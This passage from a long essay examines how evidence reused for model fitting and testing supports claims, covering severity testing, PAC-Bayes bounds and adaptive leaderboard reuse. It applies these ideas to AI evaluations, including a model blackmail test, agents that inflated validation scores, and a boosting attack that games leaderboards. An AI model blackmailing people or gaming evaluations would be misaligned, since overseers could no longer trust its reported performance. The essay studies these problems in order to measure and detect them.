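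Holding back some past data for testing would solve neither problem. If a model's behaviour in fictional dilemmas is no evidence of how it behaves at work, testing it on a thousand dilemmas that the developer held back is as uninformative as testing it on the ones she used in training.

### Frisch's reply and the risk of overfitting

Many climate scientists still distrust tuned models. The fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, rules out evaluating a model on the quantities its builders tuned it to match, and treats closely related quantities as weak tests. The philosopher Mathias Frisch defends a milder form of this caution. *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (Frisch, 2014) argues that successful predictions can be evidence that a model has good features that are "epistemically opaque", meaning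 hard to detect in any other way. *Calibration, Validation, and Confirmation* (Frisch, 2019) extends the claim to complex computer simulations in general. On his view, tuning data can confirm such a model, but less strongly than data it predicted successfully.

Steele and Werndl concede part of this. Modellers sometimes add a stand-in for a process they cannot represent, such as the behaviour of clouds, and choose it because it cancels errors elsewhere in the model. This improves the fit but makes the model less physically plausible, and the loss of plausibility may outweigh the better fit. In Bayesian terms, the tuned version had a low prior probability.

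The disagreement seems to me to turn on whether anyone can do the averaging that the Bayesian argument calls for.

Computing the average for 16 straight lines takes a few minutes. A climate model can take a supercomputer weeks or months to simulate one century, according to Bradley, Frigg and colleagues in *Philosophy of Climate Science*, so modellers can try only a few versions of it. A large neural network has far too many versions to list. Steele and Werndl are right that the order of events adds nothing when people can compute the average. But if they can't, a successful prediction is evidence about what the calculation would have shown, and Frisch's caution is justified.

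In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) identify the danger more precisely as overfitting, in which a model follows the accidental noise in its data as well as the underlying pattern. Such a model matches old data closely but predicts new data badly. Hitchcock and Sober propose that accommodating data is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A successful prediction is reassuring because an overfitted model would probably have failed. But a modeller with another safeguard may do better by fitting all the data, since more data give better estimates. Statisticians have developed several such safeguards, each of which discounts a model's fit to the data used to build it.

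### The Akaike criterion

The Akaike information criterion, which the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the 1970s, charges a model family for each parameter it fits. Steele and Werndl use a version for small samples, in which a lower score is better:

score = −ln(L)/n + p/n + p(p + 1)/(n(n − p − 1))

Here L is the probability of the data under the family's best-fitting version, n is the number of data points and p is the number of fitted parameters. The first term measures how badly the best version fits, but it understates the misfit because the modeller chose that version to suit these data. In a large sample, the understatement averages about 1/n for each fitted parameter. The second term adds this amount back for every parameter, and the third is a further correction for small samples.

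Steele and Werndl apply the criterion to six measurements of a quantity z that depends strongly on x and hardly at all on y. They compare a family of models that uses both variables, z = ax + by + c, with a smaller family that leaves out y. The larger family fits slightly better, with a first term of 3.64 against 3.65, but its penalty is 1.50 against 0.67. The smaller family therefore has the better total, 4.31 against 5.14. Steele and Werndl use all six measurements both to set the parameters and to compare the families.

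*Model Selection*, a chapter on the criterion, argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the case. On this view, the penalty does not express a general preference for simple theories. One of the facts behind it is that the model has far fewer parameters than data points, which is often untrue of large networks. For a network with a million parameters and 500 training sums, the last term has a negative denominator, and the formula no longer makes sense.

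### Cross-validation

Cross-validation measures overfitting directly. The modeller leaves out one data point, fits the family to the rest, and records how far the fitted version misses that point. She repeats this for every data point and averages the misses. Then she fits the family to all the data and uses that version for prediction. In the example with six measurements, the average miss is 19.0 for the family with y and 13.8 for the family without it, so cross-validation favours the family without y, as the Akaike criterion does. The two methods give nearly the same results in large samples.

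Cross-validation uses every data point for both fitting and testing, so it breaks the no-double-counting rule. But no data point tests a version of the model that it helped to fit. Steele and Werndl take this to show that use-novelty can matter even where the rule fails, whereas Worrall's position links the two.

This method takes more computation, because the modeller must fit the family once for each data point, or once for each group of points if she leaves out several at a time. Leaving out larger groups takes less computation, but it tests a procedure that had less data than the final one. According to Steele and Werndl, the choice of method also depends on the aim. Methods that are good at finding the family with the best predictions usually do not reliably find the true version as data accumulate, and no method generally does both.

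Repeating a large language model's full training even five times would be extremely expensive, but developers can cross-validate smaller parts, such as a classifier trained on the model's outputs. The score then measures how well the procedure for building the classifier works. It applies to the final classifier only on the assumption that this classifier is typical of what the procedure builds. Duplicates also undermine the method, because if a question appears twice in the data, the model can learn the answer from one copy when the other is left out.

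### Prequential scoring

A less demanding safeguard is to go through the data once, in order, and have the model predict each item before learning from it. The statistician Philip Dawid named this approach "prequential" in 1984, combining "predictive" and "sequential". The score is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms.

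Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses, and we compare the hypothesis that it is fair with the hypothesis that it has an unknown bias, with every value equally probable beforehand. A bias of 0.8 fits best and makes the observed sequence about 6.9 times as probable as a fair coin does. But nobody knew to choose 0.8 before the tosses, so a forecaster who accepts the second hypothesis has to start at 1/2 and update after each toss. After h heads in m tosses, her probability for heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(m + 2). The probabilities she gives to the ten observed results multiply to 1/495, whatever the order of the heads. For a fair coin the product is 1/1,024. The tosses therefore favour an unknown bias by only about 2.1 to 1, which is lower than 6.9 because she had to learn the bias from the same data.

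The figure of 1/495 is also exactly what we get by averaging over all the possible biases, as Steele and Werndl average over the versions of a family. The rules of probability guarantee this:

P(E|family) = P(e₁|family) × P(e₂|e₁, family) × P(e₃|e₁, e₂, family) × …

This partly reconciles them with the defenders of use-novelty. A Bayesian who uses all the data both to fit and to support a model family gives the family credit for each item only to the extent that the family, once fitted to the earlier items, predicted it, so each item is counted as support before it is used for fitting.

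Training a neural network in a single pass produces a prequential score with almost no extra computation. The algorithm measures the network's error on each new batch of examples before adjusting the parameters, so a log of these errors is a record of genuine predictions. The network that memorised its 500 sums would have got most of them wrong the first time they appeared. However, the log includes errors from early in training, so it measures how well the training procedure learns from such data more directly than it measures the finished network's performance. The log is also misleading if the data contain repeats, because the network is then tested on items it has already trained on.

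### PAC-Bayes bounds

The methods so far estimate how well a model will predict, but a PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on the model's error that holds with high probability. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". David McAllester proved the first such bounds in the late 1990s.

1. Before seeing the training data, the developer fixes a probability distribution over possible networks, the prior.
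2. Training replaces it with another distribution, the posterior, which might consist of the trained parameters plus a little random noise.
3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of n training examples,

true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from the posterior. The true error is the error rate on new examples from the same source.

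Suppose a developer trains on n = 10,000 examples, the divergence is 500 and δ = 0.05. Then 2√n/δ = 4,000, and its natural logarithm is about 8.3. The term under the root is 508.3/20,000, or about 0.0254, and its square root is about 0.16. With 95% confidence, a network with a training error of 3% therefore has a true error of at most about 19%. If training had not moved the distribution, the divergence would be zero and the bound would add only 2 percentage points to the training error, so the other 14 points come from fitting the network to the data.

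Memorising sharply increases this penalty. Storing the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions with no pattern in them takes about 10,000 bits, which corresponds to a divergence of about 6,900. The bound would then add 59 percentage points to the training error. Even with zero training error, it would guarantee only an error rate of at most 59%, which is worthless (technically, "vacuous") because random guessing gets half of such questions wrong.

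Unlike a Bayesian calculation, the bound remains valid even if the prior is bad, though a bad prior makes it higher. However, the developer must choose the prior independently of the examples used to compute the bound, which preserves a small part of the old requirement that evidence be unused. For example, a base model whose pretraining data included the benchmark cannot serve as the prior for a bound that counts the benchmark's items as new examples.

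Low divergences are hard to achieve with large networks. A divergence of 500 corresponds to describing a network in about 720 bits, or 90 bytes. For a network that takes one megabyte to describe, the developer would need about 110 million examples to keep the addition at 16 points. Researchers therefore compress networks before computing bounds. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published what they presented as the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. These bounds closely resemble the one above, but use the length of the compressed model in place of the divergence. The researchers counted each document as one example, and had to compress the models so severely that the models wrote poor text.

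A 2024 follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. A training set has far more tokens, so the models needed much less compression. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. In 2025, Marc Finzi and colleagues tightened the method further and argued that larger models should have a smaller gap between training and true error if the training data grows in proportion to model size.

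These results, which rely only on the training data, are strong evidence that large language models do more than memorise. But they concern how well a model predicts the next token. The bounds from 2024 cover even less, because they keep the contexts in the training text fixed and consider only which token might have followed each one. A low bound on next-token error doesn't limit how often a model gives dangerous advice.

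None of these methods can predict how a model will behave on a different kind of data. Steele and Werndl note that model-selection methods are defensible only to the extent that every item is drawn independently from the same unchanging process. A prequential record shows how well a model predicted past items, and extending it to other items requires the same assumption. Anthropic had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas for safety training, and could in principle use them to compute a bound on how often the trained model misbehaves in further dilemmas from the same generator. That bound would not limit how often the model misbehaves as an agent with access to a company's real records, because the generator did not produce that situation.

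## Severity: how easily a false claim would have passed

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo thinks the dispute over used evidence has been about the wrong thing. In her view, what matters is whether a test would have exposed the claim if it were false, and using data twice is a problem only if it makes exposure less likely. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, states two conditions. Data x are good evidence for a hypothesis H if

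1. x fits H, and
2. the test would very probably have produced a worse fit with H if H were false.

The severity with which H passes is the probability in the second condition. If H were false and results would still fit it at least as well as x does 5% of the time, the severity is 0.95. Most of the debate concerns this condition because the fit requirement is weak, requiring only that x be more probable if H is true than if H is false.

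When someone has built a claim from the data, the tester must compute this probability for the whole procedure that produced the claim, including the claims it might have produced from other data. Two people can therefore cite the same data for the same claim but have tested it to very different degrees.

### Reliable and unreliable ways to use data twice

Mayo once accepted the rule that evidence used to arrive at a claim can't also support it, but she changed her mind after her 1976 Camaro was dented. *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014) describes how a search near the scene turned up a car whose tail fin matched the dent. When the police had the car's driver, Smith, back it up to Mayo's Camaro, the fin fitted the dent perfectly, and it had silver paint chips on it. Although the dent had led Mayo to Smith, it was still excellent evidence against him,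 because an innocent driver's car would be very unlikely to match so well.

Someone measuring a table with a ruler also has no hypothesis about the length until she reads it off, so her reading is bound to fit her claim. But a good ruler rarely leads anyone to a false claim. A class average is the extreme case. A teacher who adds up her students' test scores, divides by the number of students and gets 1,121 has used every score to arrive at her claim about the average, and no further test could support it better.

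Critics of testing a claim on the data used to build it say that the fit was assured "no matter what". Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, points out that this phrase can mean either "no matter what the data are" or "no matter whether the claim is true". A procedure that builds claims to fit the data assures a fit in the first sense, but not necessarily in the second. Suppose a pollster finds that 45% of a random sample approve of the president, and reports 45% for the whole population, give or take 3 points. Her estimate always fits her sample, yet a method like hers can be right 95% of the time. By contrast, a pollster who reports at least 50% approval whatever the sample shows will do so even when the claim is false.

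Mayo's standard example of a bad double use is hunting for significance. Researchers compare breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 factors, such as diabetes, heart disease and psychological problems, and report only the factor with the smallest p-value, about 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance is at work.) If they had chosen this factor in advance, the claim of a real difference would have passed with severity 0.95. But if chance explains all 20 differences and the factors are independent, the probability that at least one of them reaches 0.05 is

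1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so the severity is only about 0.36.

Investigators compare a DNA profile with far more than 20 candidates when they search a database, but Mayo counts a DNA match as a reliable way to identify a criminal because accidental matches are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that an innocent person's profile matches with probability one in a billion and that the database holds a million people. If the culprit isn't among them, the search will still produce a match about one time in a thousand. The search therefore lowers the severity here too, but only to 0.999, so a match is still reliable evidence.

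### Hitchcock and Sober's objection

Hitchcock and Sober doubt that the severity criterion can rule out hunting for results without also ruling out ordinary measurement. In their example, which Mayo quotes, Marsha measures her desk with a tape measure, reads 150 centimetres, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She is rarely off by more than a centimetre.

If we apply the second condition to whatever claim the procedure would have produced, Marsha's tape measurement fails. Even if the desk were not about 150 centimetres wide, she would report some width and her reading would fit it, so a good fit was certain and the severity is zero. If we instead hold the reported claim fixed, her claim passes severely, as it should, because a desk of some other width would almost never give a reading of 150. But the hunters' claim passes too. If breast-feeding makes no difference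 to psychological problems, the data on those problems would fit the claim this well only 5% of the time, and that calculation leaves out the other 19 factors.

Mayo replies that both readings are mistaken. The relevant probability is that the procedure will put forward a claim when that claim is false. If the desk were 200 centimetres wide, Marsha would probably report 200, which would be true. Her procedure rarely produces a false claim, whereas the hunt produces one 64% of the time when there is nothing to find.

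This separates the two cases only once the tester has decided what counts as the procedure. If chance explains all 20 differences, the hunters will falsely report psychological problems in particular only about 3% of the time, because any of the 20 factors could have shown the largest difference. Somebody interested only in that factor might therefore claim a severity of 0.97. Mayo answers that the hunters would have reported whichever factor had the largest difference, so their method is a poor way to tell real effects from chance, even for this factor. That seems right, though she concedes that finding the relevant description of a procedure "may require some work in its own right".

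### The best of 20 checkpoints

Suppose a developer claims that a model's true accuracy on a certain kind of question is above 70%, and the model gets 296 of 400 benchmark questions right, or 74%. If its true accuracy were exactly 70%, it would do at least this well with probability

P(X ≥ 296) = Σ C(400, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.044

where the sum runs from k = 296 to 400. A lower accuracy would make such a score even rarer. The claim therefore passes with a severity of about 0.96.

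Now suppose the developer tested 20 checkpoints and reported only the best score, 74%. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 70% and their scores are independent, the probability that at least one reaches 74% is 1 − 0.956²⁰, or about 0.59. The severity therefore falls to about 0.41, even though the reported score is the same.

| Checkpoints tested | Chance that the best reaches 74% if all are truly at 70% | Severity |
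|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 59% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01 |

The developer could bring the severity back to 0.96 by requiring the best of the 20 checkpoints to score about 76.5%. Alternatively, she could test that checkpoint once on 400 new questions, where 74% would again be enough. Checkpoints from one training run are similar, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and choosing the best one usually lowers the severity less than the table shows.

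A developer with only one model can get a similar effect by adding questions until the result looks convincing. Mayo discusses a researcher who keeps collecting data until a 95% confidence interval excludes zero. This is certain to happen eventually, even when the true value is zero, so the method is no longer right 95% of the time.

Explaining away bad results can also lower severity. Immanuel Velikovsky believed that cataclysms had struck ancient civilisations, and when a culture's written records didn't mention them, he proposed that its people had collective amnesia. He could have said this of any culture without such records, whether or not its people had forgotten anything. In 1919, astronomers also set aside eclipse photographs that seemed to contradict Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight, but their analysis of the plates showed that a mirror had expanded unevenly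 and distorted the images. They used the plates both to form this explanation and to support it, and Mayo considers the inference sound because the methods were constrained to reflect the actual cause. A developer who blames a low score on faulty questions repeats Velikovsky's mistake if she would have found fault with any question the model failed. Her case is much stronger if she checks the questions it passed by the same standard.

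The calculation for the 20 checkpoints is easy because the developer kept count. Mayo expected statistics to offer similar formulas for other kinds of double use, but found that in many cases there is none. When designers revise training data after reading a model's failures, for example, nobody can list the models they would have built if the failures had been different. Mayo puts the burden on the tester to show that a claim has been well tested, so developers can't ignore a search just because they failed to log it.

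### One score, several claims

The same data can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) gives the example of 100 measurements of water temperature with an average of 152 degrees Fahrenheit and a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true mean is above 150 passes with severity 0.98, but the severity falls to 0.84 for a mean above 151 and to 0.16 for a mean above 153. Similarly, for the model that scored 74% in a single test, the claim that its accuracy is above 70% has severity 0.96, which falls to 0.80 for an accuracy above 72% and to 0.16 for one above 76%.

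Machine learning researchers often don't check how easily a false claim would have passed. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims that one model outperforms another, observes that most rankings are based only on average scores and argues that stronger claims need stronger evidence.

The 1919 eclipse data severely tested a claim about how far the Sun bends starlight, but Mayo says the data did not severely test general relativity as a whole, because they barely probed the other ways the theory could be false.

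The blackmail test is similar. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer trains a model on dilemmas like those in the test, then runs it on 100 new ones, and it never uses blackmail. A model that uses blackmail in 5% of such dilemmas would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of never using it in 100. The claim that this model's rate in dilemmas of this kind is below 5% therefore passes with severity 0.994. Training on similar dilemmas doesn't weaken this result, because any model with a rate of 5% or more would probably have used blackmail at least once, however it was trained.

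The test is much less severe for the claim that the model avoids harmful means to its goals in general. In the earlier Bayesian example, a narrowly trained model, which behaves well only in this type of story, passed the test with probability 0.9. The general claim is false of such a model, so the severity for that claim is at most 0.1. If the claim is that a model cannot do a task, however, the claim passes a more severe test when the model fails after training on the task than when it fails without that training.

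The Bayesian calculation averaged over the ways the general claim could be false, but the tester assesses severity against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. She doesn't have to estimate how common narrowly trained models are, but a far-fetched alternative can lower the severity as much as a likely one.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians object that severity leaves out how plausible a claim was before the test. Suppose 1% of a developer's checkpoints have a true accuracy of 78% and the rest have 70%. She picks one at random, tests it once, and it scores at least 74%. One of the better checkpoints does this with probability 0.975, and one of the others with probability 0.044. The probability that she has picked a better one is therefore

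(0.01 × 0.975) / (0.01 × 0.975 + 0.99 × 0.044) ≈ 0.18

The claim that this checkpoint's accuracy is above 70% is probably false, yet even a score of exactly 74% gives it a severity of 0.96.

Mayo's answer is that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. She allows prior probabilities when the quantity has a known frequency, as it does here. But most scientific claims have no such frequency. General relativity, for example, was not drawn at random from a collection of theories. The claim that a new training recipe produces safe models has no such frequency either. A developer deciding whether to release a model still needs an estimate of how plausible its safety was before the test, and severity doesn't provide one. Mayo treats deciding what to do after a test as a separate question.

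Three critics whom Mayo answers object that, in the water example, the severity of 0.16 for a mean above 153 degrees would be the same whether the water is normally at 150 degrees or at 100. Mayo replies that if 100 were normal, a reading 50 standard errors higher would make people suspect the instrument. The critics are right about the 0.16, but Mayo is more convincing about what follows from it, because showing that the mean is not 100 does nothing to rule out 151 or 152. She makes the same point with swans. One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it favours the claim that 90% are white over that claim infinitely strongly, but the true figure could still be 30% or 60%.

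*Error and Inference* (2011), a review of a book on Mayo's philosophy, asks why a Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses, could not meet her two conditions as well as a p-value does. Mayo's main answer is that a Bayes factor ignores the search that produced the result. For example, a score of 296 out of 400 is about 4.8 times as probable if a checkpoint's accuracy is 74% as if it is 70%, and the ratio is the same whether the developer tested one checkpoint or 20. Bayesians can account for the search in the prior probabilities, whereas Mayo treats it as part of the test.

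Bayesians can also treat the other 19 scores as data. If those scores cluster around 70%, the winning checkpoint was probably partly lucky, and its true accuracy is probably closer to 70% than to 74%. But Bayesians can use the scores only if the developer discloses them, and error statisticians need to know how many checkpoints the developer tried, so neither can properly assess a report that gives only the best result.

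## Choosing among models with a reused test set

The severity calculation for 20 checkpoints assumed that the developer had all 20 before testing any. More often, developers test one model and use its score to decide how to build the next. This is called adaptive reuse of the test set, and it can inflate scores far more than picking the best model from a fixed list.

### What a fresh test set guarantees

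Suppose a benchmark has n questions drawn independently from some source, and a developer tests a model that she finished before anyone drew them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the measured accuracy can differ from the true accuracy by more than ε:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

With k models, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting this limit equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin that covers all k scores at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

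ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

For 10,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k, the number of models. A developer with 1,000 finished models can therefore score them all on one test set, pick the best, and trust its score to within 2.3 points.

The derivation applies Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately, which is valid only if no model depends on the test questions. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out that a team creates such a dependency as soon as it modifies its model in response to an earlier score on the holdout, the data kept out of training. This happens even if nobody sees a test question, because the scores carry information about the answers.

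### The boosting attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits leaderboard scores. Suppose a leaderboard scores lists of answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant knows nothing about the subject.

1. She submits 1,000 lists of random answers.
2. The leaderboard reports a score for each list. About half of them score above 50% by luck, with an average of about 50.4%.
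3. She keeps those lists and discards the rest.
4. For each question, she submits the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list gets slightly more than half the questions right, and the majority vote amplifies this advantage. With about 500 kept lists, the final list gets about 57% of the questions right. Quadrupling the number of random lists to 4,000 doubles the false gain, from about 7 points to 14. This fits Blum and Hardt's theorem that the bias can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The participant would still get only half of new questions right.

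If she had picked the best of her 1,000 random lists, it would have scored about 51.6%, well within the margin for models fixed in advance. But her final list depends on 1,000 decisions to keep or discard, so it could have been any of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists. Using that number in place of k in the formula raises the margin from 2.3 points to about 19. Because the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, the possible bias grows with the square root of k when submissions depend on earlier scores.

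Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score kept improving while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. They modelled their leaderboard on that of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions and rounds scores to about five decimal places. This rounding doesn't prevent the attack, which needs scores accurate only to within 1/√n, or about 1.6 percentage points for the 4,000 public labels.

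The attack shows how badly adaptive reuse can distort scores, but ordinary developers don't submit random answers, so the usual distortion may be smaller. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient defence can keep scores accurate for many more than n² models on a test set of n examples if an adversary chooses each model after seeing the earlier scores.

### Thresholdout

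*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes letting developers consult the holdout only through a program, Thresholdout, that reveals very little about it. Thresholdout also has access to the training set. Its operator chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget.

1. The developer submits a model, and the program computes its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
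2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, which the program shifts slightly at random, it returns the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. Once the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points. If a model's accuracy is 80% on the training set and 79% on the holdout, the program returns 80%, and the developer learns only that the two figures are close. If the figures are 95% and 78%, the program returns something like 78.5%, and she learns that the model has overfitted.

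The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group while revealing little about any individual in it. Here the individuals are test questions. If no single question noticeably affects the program's answers, the developer can't tailor her next model to particular questions. The boosting attack fails because random lists score about 50% on both sets, so the program keeps returning training accuracies and reveals almost nothing about the holdout.

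Dwork and colleagues prove that the holdout needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of models tested, provided few of them overfit. But the constants in the proof are very large. Their formula requires about 69 million holdout examples to give 1,000 answers accurate to within 5 points with 95% confidence and an overfitting budget of 10. The theorem is more useful for showing how the required holdout size grows than for choosing the size of a benchmark.

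Developers of language models may not have a training accuracy comparable to the benchmark score. Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can replace the training accuracy, so a developer could use the model's accuracy on her own practice questions.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy relies on the fact that a leaderboard has to be right only about the best model so far. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 percentage point, and the leaderboard then works as follows:

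1. It computes the new submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this is lower than the best published error rate by more than the step size, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old best.

If the best published error rate is 25%, a submission with an error rate of 24.3% leaves it unchanged, while one with 23.6% lowers it to 24%.

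With steps of 1 point, the published figure can improve only about 100 times, however many models people submit. The leaderboard's whole history therefore fits into a short description, which limits how many different models the feedback could have led to. Blum and Hardt apply the formula for fixed lists to that limited number and show that the leaderboard's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than √(k/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the method and improves the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). For 10,000 questions, and ignoring constants, this reduces the term from 4.6 points to 2.5.

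A fixed step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step size automatically. This version publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models. When they ran the boosting attack against it, the bias was small. Each new record made the next one less likely, so the attacker collected few useful lists.

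The Ladder gives no accurate score for a model that does not set a record, and a participant with several accounts can weaken it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Replications on new data

Researchers can find out how much harm adaptive reuse has done in practice by testing old models on new data. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, which researchers had used to compare models for most of a decade. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the rebuilt set.

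Improvements on the old test set largely carried over to the new one, which counts against overfitting as the main cause of the drop in accuracy on the new pictures. Researchers built the later models with more feedback from the old set, so if overfitting were the main cause, those models should have lost much of their apparent advantage over earlier ones.

The new pictures in the ImageNet study were both unused and collected separately. Kaggle competitions better distinguish the effects of these two differences. The organiser splits one pool of test data in two, using one part for a public ranking during the competition and the other only once, to decide the winners. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and were surprised to find little evidence of substantial overfitting.

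Blum and Hardt had already analysed 1,785 submissions to one such competition, in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. The public ranking used 3,600 labels and the final ranking used 8,400. The 50 leading submissions did slightly better on the final labels than on the public ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and random variation between the two sets could explain the difference. The order near the top was still uncertain, because only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth in the public top ten differed significantly from the leader after a correction for the number of comparisons.

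Kaggle picks winners using data that weren't used to score entries during the competition, so competitors have a reason to avoid overfitting that many benchmark users lack. A company that advertises its model's score on a public benchmark may never have the model tested on new data.

### Why there was so little overfitting

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers behave like the Ladder without intending to. Researchers who respond only when a new model clearly beats the previous best ignore most of the small fluctuations that the boosting attack exploits.

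Horia Mania and colleagues proposed in 2019 that models are too similar for researchers to gain much from luck when choosing among them by test score. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 75% on questions like those in a test of 10,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right on about 37.5% of the questions, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If exactly one is right on only 4% of the questions, the standard error is 0.2 points, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring model gains much less from luck. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) gives the same explanation and describes choosing training settings by their test scores as common practice.

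*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a third explanation, that successful recipes are short. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude developed models with repeated feedback from a validation set. Another instance of Claude then summarised the winning recipe in a very short prompt, and a new agent tried to match the result using only this prompt and the training data. Prompts of 32 tokens were largely enough across eight datasets. One recipe for a small language model involved about 30 unusual choices, but the new agent could still match its result from a 16-token prompt and failed only when the prompt was cut to 8 tokens.

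A short prompt can't contain much information about particular validation examples, so a model rebuilt from one can't have overfitted to them very much. The formal guarantee is weaker than this suggests, because even short prompts can be written in many ways. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 16-token prompt gives a margin of nearly 10 points on 10,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although most would make no sense as instructions for rebuilding a model.

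In one experiment, agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. These false gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short prompt. In another experiment, agents that learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. At least in these experiments, limiting feedback as the Ladder does did little to hinder model development.

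### Multi-task benchmarks for language models

Most of this reassuring evidence comes from benchmarks that measure one task. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt describes how researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

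Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are equally stable. One reason is that the models' training data contains different amounts of material resembling the test. Another is that many benchmarks now combine scores from many tasks, and the combined ranking can change for irrelevant reasons.

Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position on three tasks. Model A comes first on two of them and model B on the third, so A leads. Somebody then adds two models that are worse than B on every task but better than A on the third. A's positions are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, an average of about 1.7. B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

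Combining tasks also weakens the protection that the Ladder offers. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers leaderboards whose users can decide how much weight each task gets. Suppose that on two tasks, three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. The middle model is best when both tasks count equally, and the last is best when only the second task counts. With more tasks, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each new best reveals something about the hidden questions.

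Allouah and Duchi prove that, for any fixed number of tasks, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of tasks grows in proportion to that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. In that case, going from 1,000 submissions to a million would require about 32 times as many questions, instead of twice as many.

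They also attacked copies of four language model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. Each submission was a router, a program that sends each question to one of two language models, in this case chosen at random. The attacker combined the routers by majority vote, as in the boosting attack. In one version, the leaderboard revealed a submission's average score only if it set a new record. In the other, it revealed a submission's score on every task unless an earlier submission had dominated it across the tasks.

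| Benchmark | Score gap, average only | Score gap, task scores | False winners, average only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

The score gap is the largest difference in a trial between scores on the reused and held-out questions, and in 90% of trials it was at or below the figure shown. A false winner is a router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. Allouah and Duchi used 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others. They leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Their results remove one reason to expect language model benchmarks to be as durable as ImageNet, but don't show that developers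 have overfitted to these benchmarks.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

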